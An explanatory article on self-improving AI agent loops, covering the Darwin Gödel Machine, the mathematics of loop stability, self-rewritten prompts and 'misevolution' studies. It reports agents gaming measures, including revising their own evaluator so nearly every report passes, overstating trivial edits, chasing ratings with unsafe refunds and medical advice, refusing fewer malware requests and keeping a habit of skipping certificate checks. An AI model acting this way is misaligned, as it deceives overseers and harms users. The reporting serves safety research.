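# Self-improving agent loops and how to predict their stability

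## How an agent changes its own scaffold, skills and training data

A self-improving agent loop is a procedure in which an AI agent uses records of its own work to change itself, then continues working with those changes. The agent is a program that gives a large language model a goal and tools, lets it act over many steps, and returns the result of each action to it. A change can be as small as one new line in the agent's instructions, but it can also be a rewrite of the agent's source code or further training of the model. Each version helps make the next, so both gains and mistakes can compound. Predicting the loop's stability means working out, before it runs, how far and in which direction the agent can change.

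The idea of a program that improves itself is older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it through Douglas Lenat's EURISKO and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. EURISKO, from the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules but relied on its user to remove the bad ones. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, changes its code only after proving the change worthwhile. Early systems had to search among low-level code or numerical weights. A language model can read an agent's instructions, its program and the log of a failed task, then suggest an edit in plain words, which makes self-modification far easier to try in practice.

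### The parts of an agent

Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, memory, tools, and the control code that decides what runs next. Many papers call this a harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also includes sandboxes, permission limits and validators (programs that check the model's output). A model on its own keeps nothing between calls, so anything that lasts from one task to the next must be stored in the weights or the scaffold. Notes that the agent makes during a task and discards at the end belong to neither, so changing them is part of ordinary work and doesn't change the agent itself.

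A skill is a stored procedure, in text or code, that the agent can reuse on later tasks. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes the usual form as a folder containing a guidance file, often named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and reference documents. The agent loads the folder when a task requires it and so gains an ability without retraining. Because people write many skills by hand, *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) separates acquiring a skill from evolving it, which means revising and re-checking an existing skill. Some skills also act on the agent itself, such as a procedure for writing new tools. An agent that can revise such a skill can change how it modifies itself.

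### The steps of the loop

The founder is the initial version of the agent, which people check before the loop begins. From then on, the version in use at any moment is called the incumbent. It works through tasks and leaves records of its steps and their outcomes. A model, often the one that powers the agent, uses these records to propose an edit. The agent with that edit applied is the candidate. A test scores the candidate, and then a rule called the acceptance gate determines whether it replaces the incumbent. Many loops also keep an archive of earlier versions and their scores, and a later round may edit or run one of those versions.

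All of this fits in one line:

$$S_{k+1} = F(S_k, E_k)$$

Here *k* is the round number. *S* is the state that carries over from one round to the next: the scaffold with its skills and memory, the archive, and the weights if the loop trains them. *E* is the evidence from the round, which includes the records of the agent's runs and the test results. *F* is the whole update procedure, from proposing a change to storing the result. The evidence comes from runs of the current version, so the loop partly produces the material it learns from. *F* is also random in practice, because a language model given the same records twice may propose different edits.

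In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same formula for loops that don't change the model, and add that the incumbent stays when the gate admits nothing. They set two conditions for such a loop. The system must build or choose its changes from feedback on its own runs and keep the means to do so again. Accepted changes must also persist and load in a later run. Learning a reusable procedure meets these conditions, but appending to a log under fixed rules does not. Wei and colleagues call the process self-evolution and reserve "self-improvement" for a gain that a comparison has established. The more common phrase "self-improvement loop" can mislead, because the formula doesn't guarantee that *S* gets better from round to round.

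### An invented example: the support agent

In this invented example, a home internet provider runs a customer-support agent that answers about 300 tickets a day. The agent uses a model whose weights never change. Twelve skill files contain its instructions for handling refunds, slow connections, house moves and other requests. Every night a program collects the day's tickets, with each customer's rating and a note of whether a human had to step in. The model reads them and rewrites one or more of the skill files.

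The rewritten files are the candidate. The program runs the candidate and the current files on 200 old tickets that the company has good answers for. If the candidate scores higher, it goes live in the morning and the previous files go into the archive. The nightly rewrite has no access to the 200 test tickets, the scoring code, the gate, or the refund limit, which the payment system enforces. In the formula, *S* is the skill files and the archive, and *E* is the day's tickets and the night's scores.

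*SkillForge* (2026) describes a similar real system, in which agents provide cloud technical support. Other agents, a "Diagnostician" and an "Optimizer", revise the support agents' skills based on how their replies compare with the solutions that human experts gave in past tickets. One large difference from the invented company is that, in production, a human engineer sees each draft reply and decides whether to send it.

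### What the loops edit

Researchers classify self-improving agents in several ways. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), for instance, lists model, memory, tool and workflow evolution. To predict how a loop will behave, it helps to consider the agent's edits in order of reach, from narrowest to widest.

Some agents change their own prompts or memory. *AutoSci* (2026) describes Reflexion (2023) as a system in which the agent puts its feedback into words and stores the result as lessons. Promptbreeder (2023) evolves the prompts themselves. An agent that updates its memory also has to choose what to discard. SAGE, a system reviewed in *ReCreate* (2026), uses the forgetting curve from psychology to decide what to keep.

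Skills and tools have a wider effect, because one file can influence every task of its type. In *SkillClaw* (2026), an agent receives each round's session records, looks for patterns of failure and success, and writes new or updated SKILL.md files. A history folder keeps each earlier version of a skill with the evidence for it. Tools can quickly save more effort than they take to build, though the evidence so far is limited. Wei and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote itself two spreadsheet tools in a simulated office job. On the first task, its tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but it took 54.9 percent longer and used 15.7 percent more tokens (the word fragments in which providers count usage). Savings appeared from the second task on. Wei and colleagues also note that two sets of figures from the demonstration disagree, so the direction of the changes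 is more credible than the amounts.

A loop may edit the agent's own program, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Wei and colleagues distinguish this from milder kinds of edit by the role of what is edited, regardless of the language it is written in. Rewriting a stored memory entry changes what the program reads, while rewriting the function that manages memory changes how the program works and may change the inputs to parts that were not edited.

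The last kind of change is to training data and weights. SEAL (2025) has a model write its own training data and then train on it. *SIA* (2026) edits the scaffold until it stops changing much, then changes the weights. In a preprint from November 2026, a model changes its own weights without a training step. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at six US universities gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a set of graded practice problems in mathematics and up to 20 trials per session. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent, but the model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. The work covers one model family, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Every session began from the original weights, so the experiment repeated a single step of a loop and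 gains did not accumulate.

### Where the signal comes from

A loop needs some basis for preferring one edit to another. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026), language models repeatedly rewrote expert-written skills with no task, test run or evaluation to guide them. Every model then did worse with the rewritten skills on every benchmark, including an average drop of 15 points on SkillsBench after thirty rounds. The rewriting pulled the text toward what the model would have written from the topic alone, and expert knowledge that the model lacked was lost first. In the formula's terms, *E* was empty, so only the model's habits drove *F*.

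Most loops take their evidence either from a benchmark or from deployment. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, so the loop can run the incumbent and the candidate on identical tasks as often as it likes and get a clean comparison on those tasks. Deployment supplies real tasks, but they shift from week to week and rarely come with known answers. The support agent's customers also rated only the incumbent's replies, and collecting more of these ratings would not by itself show how they would have rated the candidate's. The company uses its 200 old tickets to fill this gap, as *SkillForge* uses the experts' solutions.

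Other systems filter deployment evidence before they use it. *SkillsVote* (2026) breaks runs into subtasks, discards those that failed or whose outcome is uncertain, and lets only successful exploration trigger a change to the skill library. This keeps the agent from learning from bad runs, but showing that an edited skill does better than the old one requires testing it. IBM's *ALTK Evolve*, a released tool, mines an agent's traces for general rules, rates each for frequency, impact and confidence, and keeps the useful ones. IBM's own figures show a gain of 8.9 points on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, and 14.2 points on the hardest tasks there.

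### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes the best-documented loop that edits an agent's code. The loop relies on benchmark tests instead of the proofs that the Gödel machine requires. It starts with a deliberately plain coding agent that has a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views files and edits them, but only by overwriting the whole file.

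The archive starts with the founder alone. In each round the system draws parents from it at random, with weights that favour agents that score well and have few working children:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

In this formula, α is the share of benchmark tasks that agent *i* solved, and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. An agent that solves 50 percent of the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, compared with about 0.047 for a childless agent that solves 20 percent. Once the stronger agent has nine children that can still edit code, its weight falls to 0.05, close to that of the weaker agent. Selection excludes only agents with a perfect score, so every other agent has some chance of becoming a parent.

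The next step is the self-edit. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, and the hidden tests for that task. It picks one general improvement and writes it up as a software request. The parent carries out the request on its own code, and the result is the child. Since the diagnosing model sees the hidden tests, an edit could in principle include answers to them. Zhang and colleagues checked logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

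Each child is tested in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, a child first attempts 10 tasks that show whether it can edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two, it is tested on more tasks, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the stages are 10 and 50 tasks.

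A child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scores below its parent. On SWE-bench, 51.3 percent of the children met this condition. Because the rule is so lenient, the search has no single incumbent. Wei and colleagues draw a general distinction between archiving a version, which only preserves it for further search, and adopting it, which means using it on later tasks. The lenient rule was useful here because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents, but their descendants later outscored every earlier version.

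After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 percent for the initial agent. The Polyglot score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is fairer because when many agents are compared on only 50 tasks, part of the best agent's lead will be luck. The edits were the sort a programmer might make. They let the agent view a file by line range, replace a string instead of the whole file, and make several attempts from which a model chose the best.

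Zhang and colleagues also switched parts of the system off. The table gives the final scores on the tasks used in the search.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Founder makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row matters most for claims about self-improvement. SWE-bench scores rose by 19 points when the initial agent did all the editing, and by another 11 when improved agents edited themselves. The complete system's SWE-bench result comes from a single run, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Three runs on Polyglot, a cheaper benchmark, averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

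How far the gains carry over to other models is less clear than the paper suggests. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench raised the score on that benchmark from 19.0 to 59.5 percent when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, raised the score by only a little over one point when the researchers swapped in either Claude model.

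The agents could not change the model's weights, how the archive was kept or how the system chose parents. They also could not change the benchmark, which people set before the first round. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes a successor that lets agents edit the instructions for improvement but keeps the archive process fixed.

### What lies outside, and how common these loops are

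AI laboratories also use AI systems to write code and run experiments for their next model. This differs from an agent changing itself, because the work contributes to another model, which people decide to train and release, and the system that did the work does not continue running in a changed form. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar boundary between improvement that takes effect within a running deployment and data that a deployment only saves for a separate training process later. A model that edits another model is not changing itself either. The Rio Times reports a case from November 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's large model, altered 0.016 percent of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, but Astra itself did not change.

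There is only rough evidence of how common each kind of loop is. Ren and colleagues describe self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes into deployed systems, with applications from software engineering to robotics. They say that changes to the scaffold are faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights, and Wei and colleagues add that scaffold changes work even when the model is behind a provider's interface and its weights are inaccessible. Consistent with this, SEAL is the only one of the ten systems named in *AutoSci*'s review of agent evolution that trains the model, though the review is by builders of a memory-centred system and is not a full count. Skill and memory loops are the most clearly established in practice, as *SkillForge* is used in technical support and IBM's tool is open to any developer. The experiments above in which an agent rewrites its whole program,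 or a model rewrites its own weights, took place in research settings, on coding and mathematics benchmarks where a machine can check the answer.

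## What it means for a self-modifying loop to be stable

Researchers use "stable" for at least six different properties of a self-improvement loop. A loop can have one of them and lack the others, so the word is unclear unless the writer specifies which one. For example, the support agent from the previous section could be called stable if its skill files stopped changing, if its refund decisions stayed close to the founder's even though the files changed every night, or if its test score never dropped however much the files changed.

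### Six properties

In the table, $S_0$ is the founder and $S_k$ is the state of the loop after *k* rounds.

| Property | Formal statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | $d(S_k, S^*) \to 0$ as $k \to \infty$ | The state settles on one version, $S^*$ |
| Bounded drift | $D(S_k, S_0) \le B$ for every $k$ | Behaviour never moves further than $B$ from the founder's |
| Non-falling performance | $P(S_{k+1}) \ge P(S_k)$ for every $k$ | No version performs worse than the one before |
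| Preserved safety | $S_k \in G$ for every $k$ | Every version has a stated safety property |
| Self-stopping | $T < \infty$ | The loop's own rule ends it after finitely many rounds |
| Lasting learnability | $\Pr\left(\sup_{h \in H_k} \lvert \hat R_n(h) - R(h) \rvert \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1-\delta$ for every $k$ | Results on a sample remain a reliable guide to new cases |

The distance *d* measures how much two states differ, for instance by the number of words that differ between two sets of skill files. Drift, *D*, measures how much behaviour differs, for instance by the share of the 200 test tickets on which two versions act differently. *P* is performance on some stated measure, *G* is the set of versions with the safety property, and *T* is the round in which the loop ends itself. In the last row, $H_k$ is the family of predictors that the agent can choose from in round *k*. $\hat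 R_n(h)$ is the error rate of predictor *h* on *n* examples, and $R(h)$ is its error rate over all cases from the same source. These error rates should differ by at most ε, except with probability δ, and the same *n* has to suffice in every round.

The update procedure is random, so a claim that the loop is stable usually comes with a probability. It matters whether that probability covers one round or all of them. If each new version has a 99 percent chance of being safe, independently of the rest, the chance that 100 versions in a row are safe is about 37 percent.

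Drift is also easy to underestimate when people check it one update at a time. *MMLA* (2026), a design for agents that learn through memory, includes a bound on how far many small updates can carry an agent:

$$TV(\pi_K, \pi_0) \le \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sqrt{\kappa_i/2}$$

Here π is the set of probabilities with which the agent picks its next output in one fixed situation. *TV*, the total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two versions of the agent give to any event. Each κ limits the change made by one update, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. If every κ is 0.0002, each update adds at most 0.01 to *TV*. After ten updates *TV* is at most 0.1, but after a hundred the bound is 1, which is uninformative because *TV* can't exceed 1.

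Performance must be judged by a named measure. *MMLA* also proves that any update that changes behaviour is a loss by some measure. An average can conceal such a loss. Suppose the support agent's score on refunds falls from 90 to 84 while its score on slow connections rises from 70 to 82. The average rises from 80 to 83, even though the agent is worse at refunds. Researchers in continual learning, the study of systems that learn one task after another, would call this a failure of stability, by which they mean keeping old skills. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies that sense to self-improving agents, which must change their own control rules but risk destroying earlier abilities if they do so without restriction.

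Safety has to hold for every version of the agent, so checking only the first one isn't enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) defines the problem as whether an agent stays safe as it transforms and reuses what it has stored.

Learnability is the least familiar of the six. Ordinary learning theory studies a learner that picks a predictor from a fixed family, but *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that a self-modifying learner may also pick which family becomes available next. If the support agent gains the ability to add a separate rule for each past ticket, it can match every ticket it has seen, but this is no evidence that it will handle the next customer correctly. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws from this the worry that an agent could keep its short-term performance while its edits make later human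 corrections less effective.

### Contraction and fixed points

The mathematics of convergence is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose that each nightly rewrite cuts the refund file to half its length and then adds 300 words:

$$x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + 300$$

Suppose an agent rewrites a file every night. A file of 1,000 words shrinks to 800, 700, 650 and 625 words on successive nights, while a file of 200 words grows to 400, 500, 550 and 575. Both approach 600 words, the fixed point, which is the length a rewrite leaves unchanged. The gap between the two files starts at 800 words and halves every night, so the contraction factor is 0.5.

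In general, an update *F* is a contraction if some number *c* below one satisfies

$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le c \, d(x, y)$$

for every pair of states. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and the loop approaches it exponentially fast from any start, as *S-AI-Recursive* (2026) notes in a review of these tools. (The theorem assumes a space with no missing limit points, such as the number line.) After *k* rounds the remaining distance is at most $c^k$ times the original one. In the example, a file that starts 400 words too long is less than half a word away after ten nights.

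A fixed point alone guarantees much less. The rule $x_{k+1} = 1.1\,x_k - 60$ also has a fixed point at 600, but its factor of 1.1 makes small differences grow. A file of 610 words reaches about 1,770 words after 50 nights. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point for a continuous update that maps a closed, bounded, convex set into itself, but it doesn't guarantee that the loop will reach one. The rule $x_{k+1} = 1000 - x_k$ has a fixed point at 500, yet a file that starts at 300 words alternates between 300 and 700 words forever.

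Randomness weakens the result from convergence to bounded drift. If each rewrite in the first example adds between 280 and 320 words, the length never settles on one value, but it ends up within 40 words of 600 and stays there. *SAHOO* (2026) applies a similar recurrence to the measured drift of self-improving models.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never rises along the path of the loop. For the contracting file length, half the squared distance from the fixed point will do:

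$$V(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x - 600)^2$$

Starting from 1,000 words, *V* takes the values 80,000, 20,000, 5,000 and 1,250. The method is useful because it doesn't require working out the whole path. It is enough to show that one step from any state other than the fixed point lowers *V*, given some conditions on how smooth and well-behaved *V* and the update are. A quantity that never rises doesn't guarantee convergence if it can stay the same. For example, when the file alternates between 300 and 700 words, half the squared distance from 500 is 20,000 every night.

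A Lyapunov function for an agent's skill files can be a simple count, such as the number of contradictions in the text. If the files contain 12 contradictions and the acceptance gate admits only rewrites that leave fewer, it can admit at most 12 rewrites, whatever the model proposes. The files must eventually stop changing, so the loop converges, but the nightly program could keep proposing rewrites forever. This argument depends on an accurate count. If a language model does the counting and gives a different answer each time, the limit of 12 no longer holds.

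If the test score never falls and can't exceed 100, it must approach some final value. But the files may never settle, because a gate that accepts ties may let them rotate among versions with the same score.

### Applying the mathematics to text

Nobody can yet check the contraction condition for a language model over all possible texts, so Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, measured the outputs of loops instead. He gave an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a sentence about music and fed each output back in for 50 rounds. After each round he turned the text into a vector and measured its similarity to earlier vectors on a scale fitted to human judgements.

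When the prompt asked for a slightly more fluent sentence with the same meaning, each version had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95 to the one before it, and similarity to the original sentence settled near 0.75. When the prompt instead asked for a summary followed by an abstract negation, successive similarities ranged mostly from 0.2 to 0.6, and the text soon bore little relation to the original. Tacheny calls the first loop contractive because it stayed in one region, but this describes only 50 rounds and is weaker than the mathematical condition for contraction. The number of regions also depended on the radius he permitted for a cluster, with the same run forming five clusters, then two, then one as he widened it.

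These loops rewrote a sentence under a fixed prompt, so the agent itself never changed. They show how far the instruction can determine whether a loop settles, but not whether settling is good. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) finds the same gap in earlier work on models that revise their own outputs, which had no common test to distinguish a loop that has only settled from one that has improved.

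### How the properties come apart

A loop can converge to a harmful state. Suppose that customers give higher ratings when the support agent skips the identity check before a refund, and that each nightly rewrite moves the agent halfway toward never checking. The share of refunds paid without a check goes from 20 percent to 60, 80, 90 and 95 percent. This is a contraction with a factor of 0.5, and it converges as steadily as the file length, but its fixed point is an agent that never checks identity before paying a refund. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in real systems, where one model sets tasks, another solves them, and the two increasingly agree on wrong answers.

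An agent can get better at its task while becoming less safe. If the support agent copies solved tickets into its skill files as examples, its replies may become more like the experts' and raise its score. But the files now also contain customers' addresses, which the agent may repeat to strangers. The gate accepts the change because it compares only scores. Pu and colleagues report that SEABench, a test of evolving personal assistants, found this pattern of task gains followed by safety failures. *Misevolution*, another study in their survey, looks for such harm in models, memory, tools and workflows.

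An unsafe change can also outlast its cause. In an experiment that the survey describes, Roesner and Kohno tested hyperagents, the successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine that can edit the instructions they use to improve themselves. Some benchmark tasks used websites whose security certificates no outside authority had signed, and the agents added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

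Sometimes a loop's measured performance rises but its actual performance does not. Pu and colleagues cite a system that revised both its skills and its evaluator. Once the researchers removed the fixed reference points for evaluation, nearly every report passed one of the metrics. Performance on that metric would hardly ever fall, even if the reports got worse.

### Six models rewriting their own prompts

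*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that stopping is a separate property. Stroganov gave six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Every run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and either committed the draft or declared convergence. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

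Each run used one of three instructions. "Freedom" set no goal, "happiness" told the model to make itself happier, and "improvement" told it to create a better version of itself, without defining "better". Each model ran three times under each instruction, for a total of 54 runs. There was no outside benchmark, so each model proposed changes, evaluated them and decided which to keep.

Both Claude models declared convergence in every run, usually within three rounds. GPT-4o did so in one run of nine. The table also gives the results of a blind audit, described below.

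| Model | Runs declaring convergence | Drafts rejected | Audit: new prompt better | Audit: old prompt better | Audit: no reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | not audited | not audited | not audited |
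| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model and less on the instruction. The Claude models account for much of that result. Among the other four models, 9 of 12 runs converged under "freedom", 3 of 12 under "happiness" and 1 of 12 under "improvement", so the instruction mattered a great deal for them. These rates are imprecise because each model had only three runs per instruction.

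Stroganov let one GPT-4o "improvement" run continue to round 101 to check whether the 20-round limit had cut it off before a natural stopping point. The model still hadn't declared convergence. The prompt stayed at roughly 200 to 300 words, but in a typical round about 30 percent of its distinct words were new. In round 50 the model labeled its revision a major advance, though it had kept all eight sections and replaced headings and adjectives, such as "Innovative" with "Pioneering". The core values in the prompt persisted through the whole run, while their wording kept changing. The run shows that constant stated values don't make the loop stop, though 101 rounds can't prove that it never would.

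In other runs, stopping did not coincide with convergence in the mathematical sense. In two of Grok-4's three "improvement" runs, successive prompts shared at least 95 percent of their distinct words by round 10, but the model kept committing changes until it ran out of room for text. One of those changes added only the words "health literacy". In a "happiness" run, Gemini-3 Pro cycled through personas such as the Weaver and the Gardener, criticising each before replacing it, like the file that alternates between two lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped one run after cutting its prompt from 269 words to 8, so a loop that stops early may still have changed a lot. A declaration of convergence shows only that the model decided to stop, because Stroganov didn't restart the finished runs to see whether the model would leave its final prompt alone.

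The blind audit tested whether the committed changes in the "improvement" runs were improvements. For each sampled change, the model answered one of its own earlier test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, under the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a preference counted only if both judgments agreed. The audit made 76 comparisons and left out Gemini-3 Pro, which was no longer available.

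In all 20 of GPT-4o's comparisons, the verdict flipped when the order was swapped. Its changes may have made no difference, or GPT-4o may favour one position regardless of content when it judges. We can't tell which from the audit. GPT-5.1's new prompts lost more often than they won, often because the answers became wordier. Most of the Claude models' wins came from the first change, when the old prompt was empty. Only six comparisons tested their later changes, and two favoured the new prompt, two the old one and two neither. Across all five models, a first self-written prompt beat having no prompt in just 9 of 16 comparisons.

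Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes and rationales from the "improvement" runs and found none that mentioned chance as a possible explanation for a difference between two test conversations. A model that commits to a change based on one conversation has little protection against noise.

The findings about values are based only on what the prompts state. A model can mislead people even if its prompt calls for honesty, and Stroganov ran no standard test of behaviour or safety. The audit does compare behaviour, but the model under study is also the judge, so the audit shows which differences that model can detect, not whether the answers were objectively better. Claude also helped write the paper, which Stroganov discloses as a possible source of bias.

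### What "in advance" adds

All of these experiments show what a loop did. A prediction is about rounds that haven't happened yet. It is based on the loop's design or on a pilot (a short trial run), and its assumptions are stated before the long run begins.

The limit of 12 accepted rewrites is a claim from design, since it follows from the gate and the count without a trial run. We can also conclude from the design that no version of the skill files can make the support agent pay out more than its refund limit, because the payment system enforces the limit and the nightly rewrite can't edit that system. This assumes that the agent has no other way to make payments. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes a broader design check, which is to determine whether the set of solutions the agent can reach is fixed or can expand. According to the paper, frozen model weights don't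 guarantee a fixed set, since new tools or control code can expand it.

The company could run a pilot to estimate numbers that the design doesn't specify. It could run the loop for ten nights from two different sets of skill files and measure how quickly the two runs converge in behaviour. If the distance between them shrinks by about half each night, 0.5 is a reasonable estimate of the contraction factor for similar files and tickets. Applying that estimate to a full year assumes that later rewrites will act as the early ones did. A new model, a price rise that changes what customers write about, or a skill that alters the rewriting procedure would each break that assumption. Tacheny similarly cautions that 50 rounds of his own loops don't rule out a later change in behaviour.

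Writing down a stability claim before the run prevents a company from searching the results for some quantity that stayed constant, which is easy to find after a long run. Pu and colleagues similarly recommend setting the thresholds for accepting an update in advance. For the support agent, a usable claim might be that, with at least 95 percent probability, no version over the next 90 nights will act differently from the founder on more than 20 of the 200 test tickets, as long as the model, the gate and the rewriting procedure stay the same. The company can check every part of that claim and knows which changes would require a new one.

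## How safety is lost while scores rise, and what restores it

A gate that compares only task scores can accept a change that makes the agent less safe. This has happened in experiments from 2025 and 2026 without an attacker or a harmful instruction. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term misevolution for cases where an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended behaviour that is undesirable or harmful. They looked for it in the agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow, which is the sequence of model calls and other steps it follows on a task.

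### Misevolution through memory

SE-Agent is a coding agent that turns its past attempts into written strategies and reads them on later tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, for three rounds on 50 bug reports from SWE-bench. They then sent it 160 requests to write malware, first without the stored strategies and then with them. Refusals fell from 159 (99.4 percent) to 87 (54.4 percent), and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

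With strategies from ordinary bug fixing in its memory and the model's weights unchanged, the agent solved 60 percent of 50 SWE-bench tasks, up from 46 percent. A gate based only on that score would have accepted the new memory. All of these figures come from one set of strategies, and another run might produce a larger or smaller fall in safety.

An agent can also learn from its memory to chase good ratings in ways that harm the customer. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the model a record of past actions with their ratings, then a new request for which the best-rated action was wrong. In one medical case, the record showed low ratings for sending people to hospital. When a user reported a gunshot wound, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the user to an emergency room and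 reasoned that the low ratings probably came from people with minor complaints.

In one run of the 40 cases, the number of unsafe answers ranged from 14 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model gave an unsafe answer without the memory. The researchers wrote the misleading records themselves, so these counts measure how readily a model follows a bad pattern, not how often such patterns arise in practice.

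In a separate simulation, the pattern formed on its own. An agent using Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of customer service, and the researchers tested it on ten fixed queries every ten rounds. Its safety was stable at first, then collapsed at round 60, so a company that piloted this loop for 50 rounds would have predicted a stable agent. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

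### Weights, workflow and tools

Safety declined more gradually when the model trained itself. In Absolute Zero, a single model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. Shao and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training, and all four became less safe on standard sets of harmful requests. They also repeated the training for 200 steps on two of the models, measuring safety every ten steps, and it trended steadily downward.

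The self-made problems contained nothing harmful, so Shao and colleagues looked for another cause. They took the correct solutions from one model's training and taught the original model to imitate them, without reinforcement learning. This model gave fewer safe responses, 52.25 percent compared with 63.5 percent after the usual training. They suspect that the pressure to do well at the task reduces safety. Both methods apply that pressure, though, so the comparison mainly shows that the loss of safety doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

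SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, also acted less safely as its scores rose. After training on tasks of increasing difficulty, it completed 40.5 percent of a set of tasks in a code editor, up from 13.0 percent. But it also carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites that it had avoided.

A change of workflow can reduce safety while raising scores, even when every step looks harmless. AFlow is a program that searches for the workflow that scores best on a benchmark. After 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, it settled on a workflow in which a model chooses among three independent attempts. Accuracy on HumanEval rose from 81.6 to 93.3 percent, while refusals of malware requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The choosing step tended to pick more detailed answers, which are often better for programming exercises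 but may be more dangerous for malware requests.

Agents that write their own tools can store a mistake and repeat it. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. In the second, the agent reused the tool where a flaw would matter, for example on an archive built to write files outside the chosen folder. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of the second tasks. GPT-4o had the highest rate, which is the "over 76%" quoted in the paper's introduction. In about half of the unsafe cases the tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check.

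Tools from outside were a greater problem. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28 percent of the 371 samples.

### How far the first remedies worked

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each route. They gave the self-trained model extra safety training on 1,000 examples, and they told the agent with memory to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. They added an instruction to the workflow's choosing step to avoid harmful answers. For outside tools, they told the model to judge whether a project was safe before packaging it.

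| What changed | Task score, before → after | Safety measure | Before the change | After the change | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B) | 64.8% → 74.4% (mathematics) | Safe responses | higher | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | 46.0% → 60.0% (SWE-bench) | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
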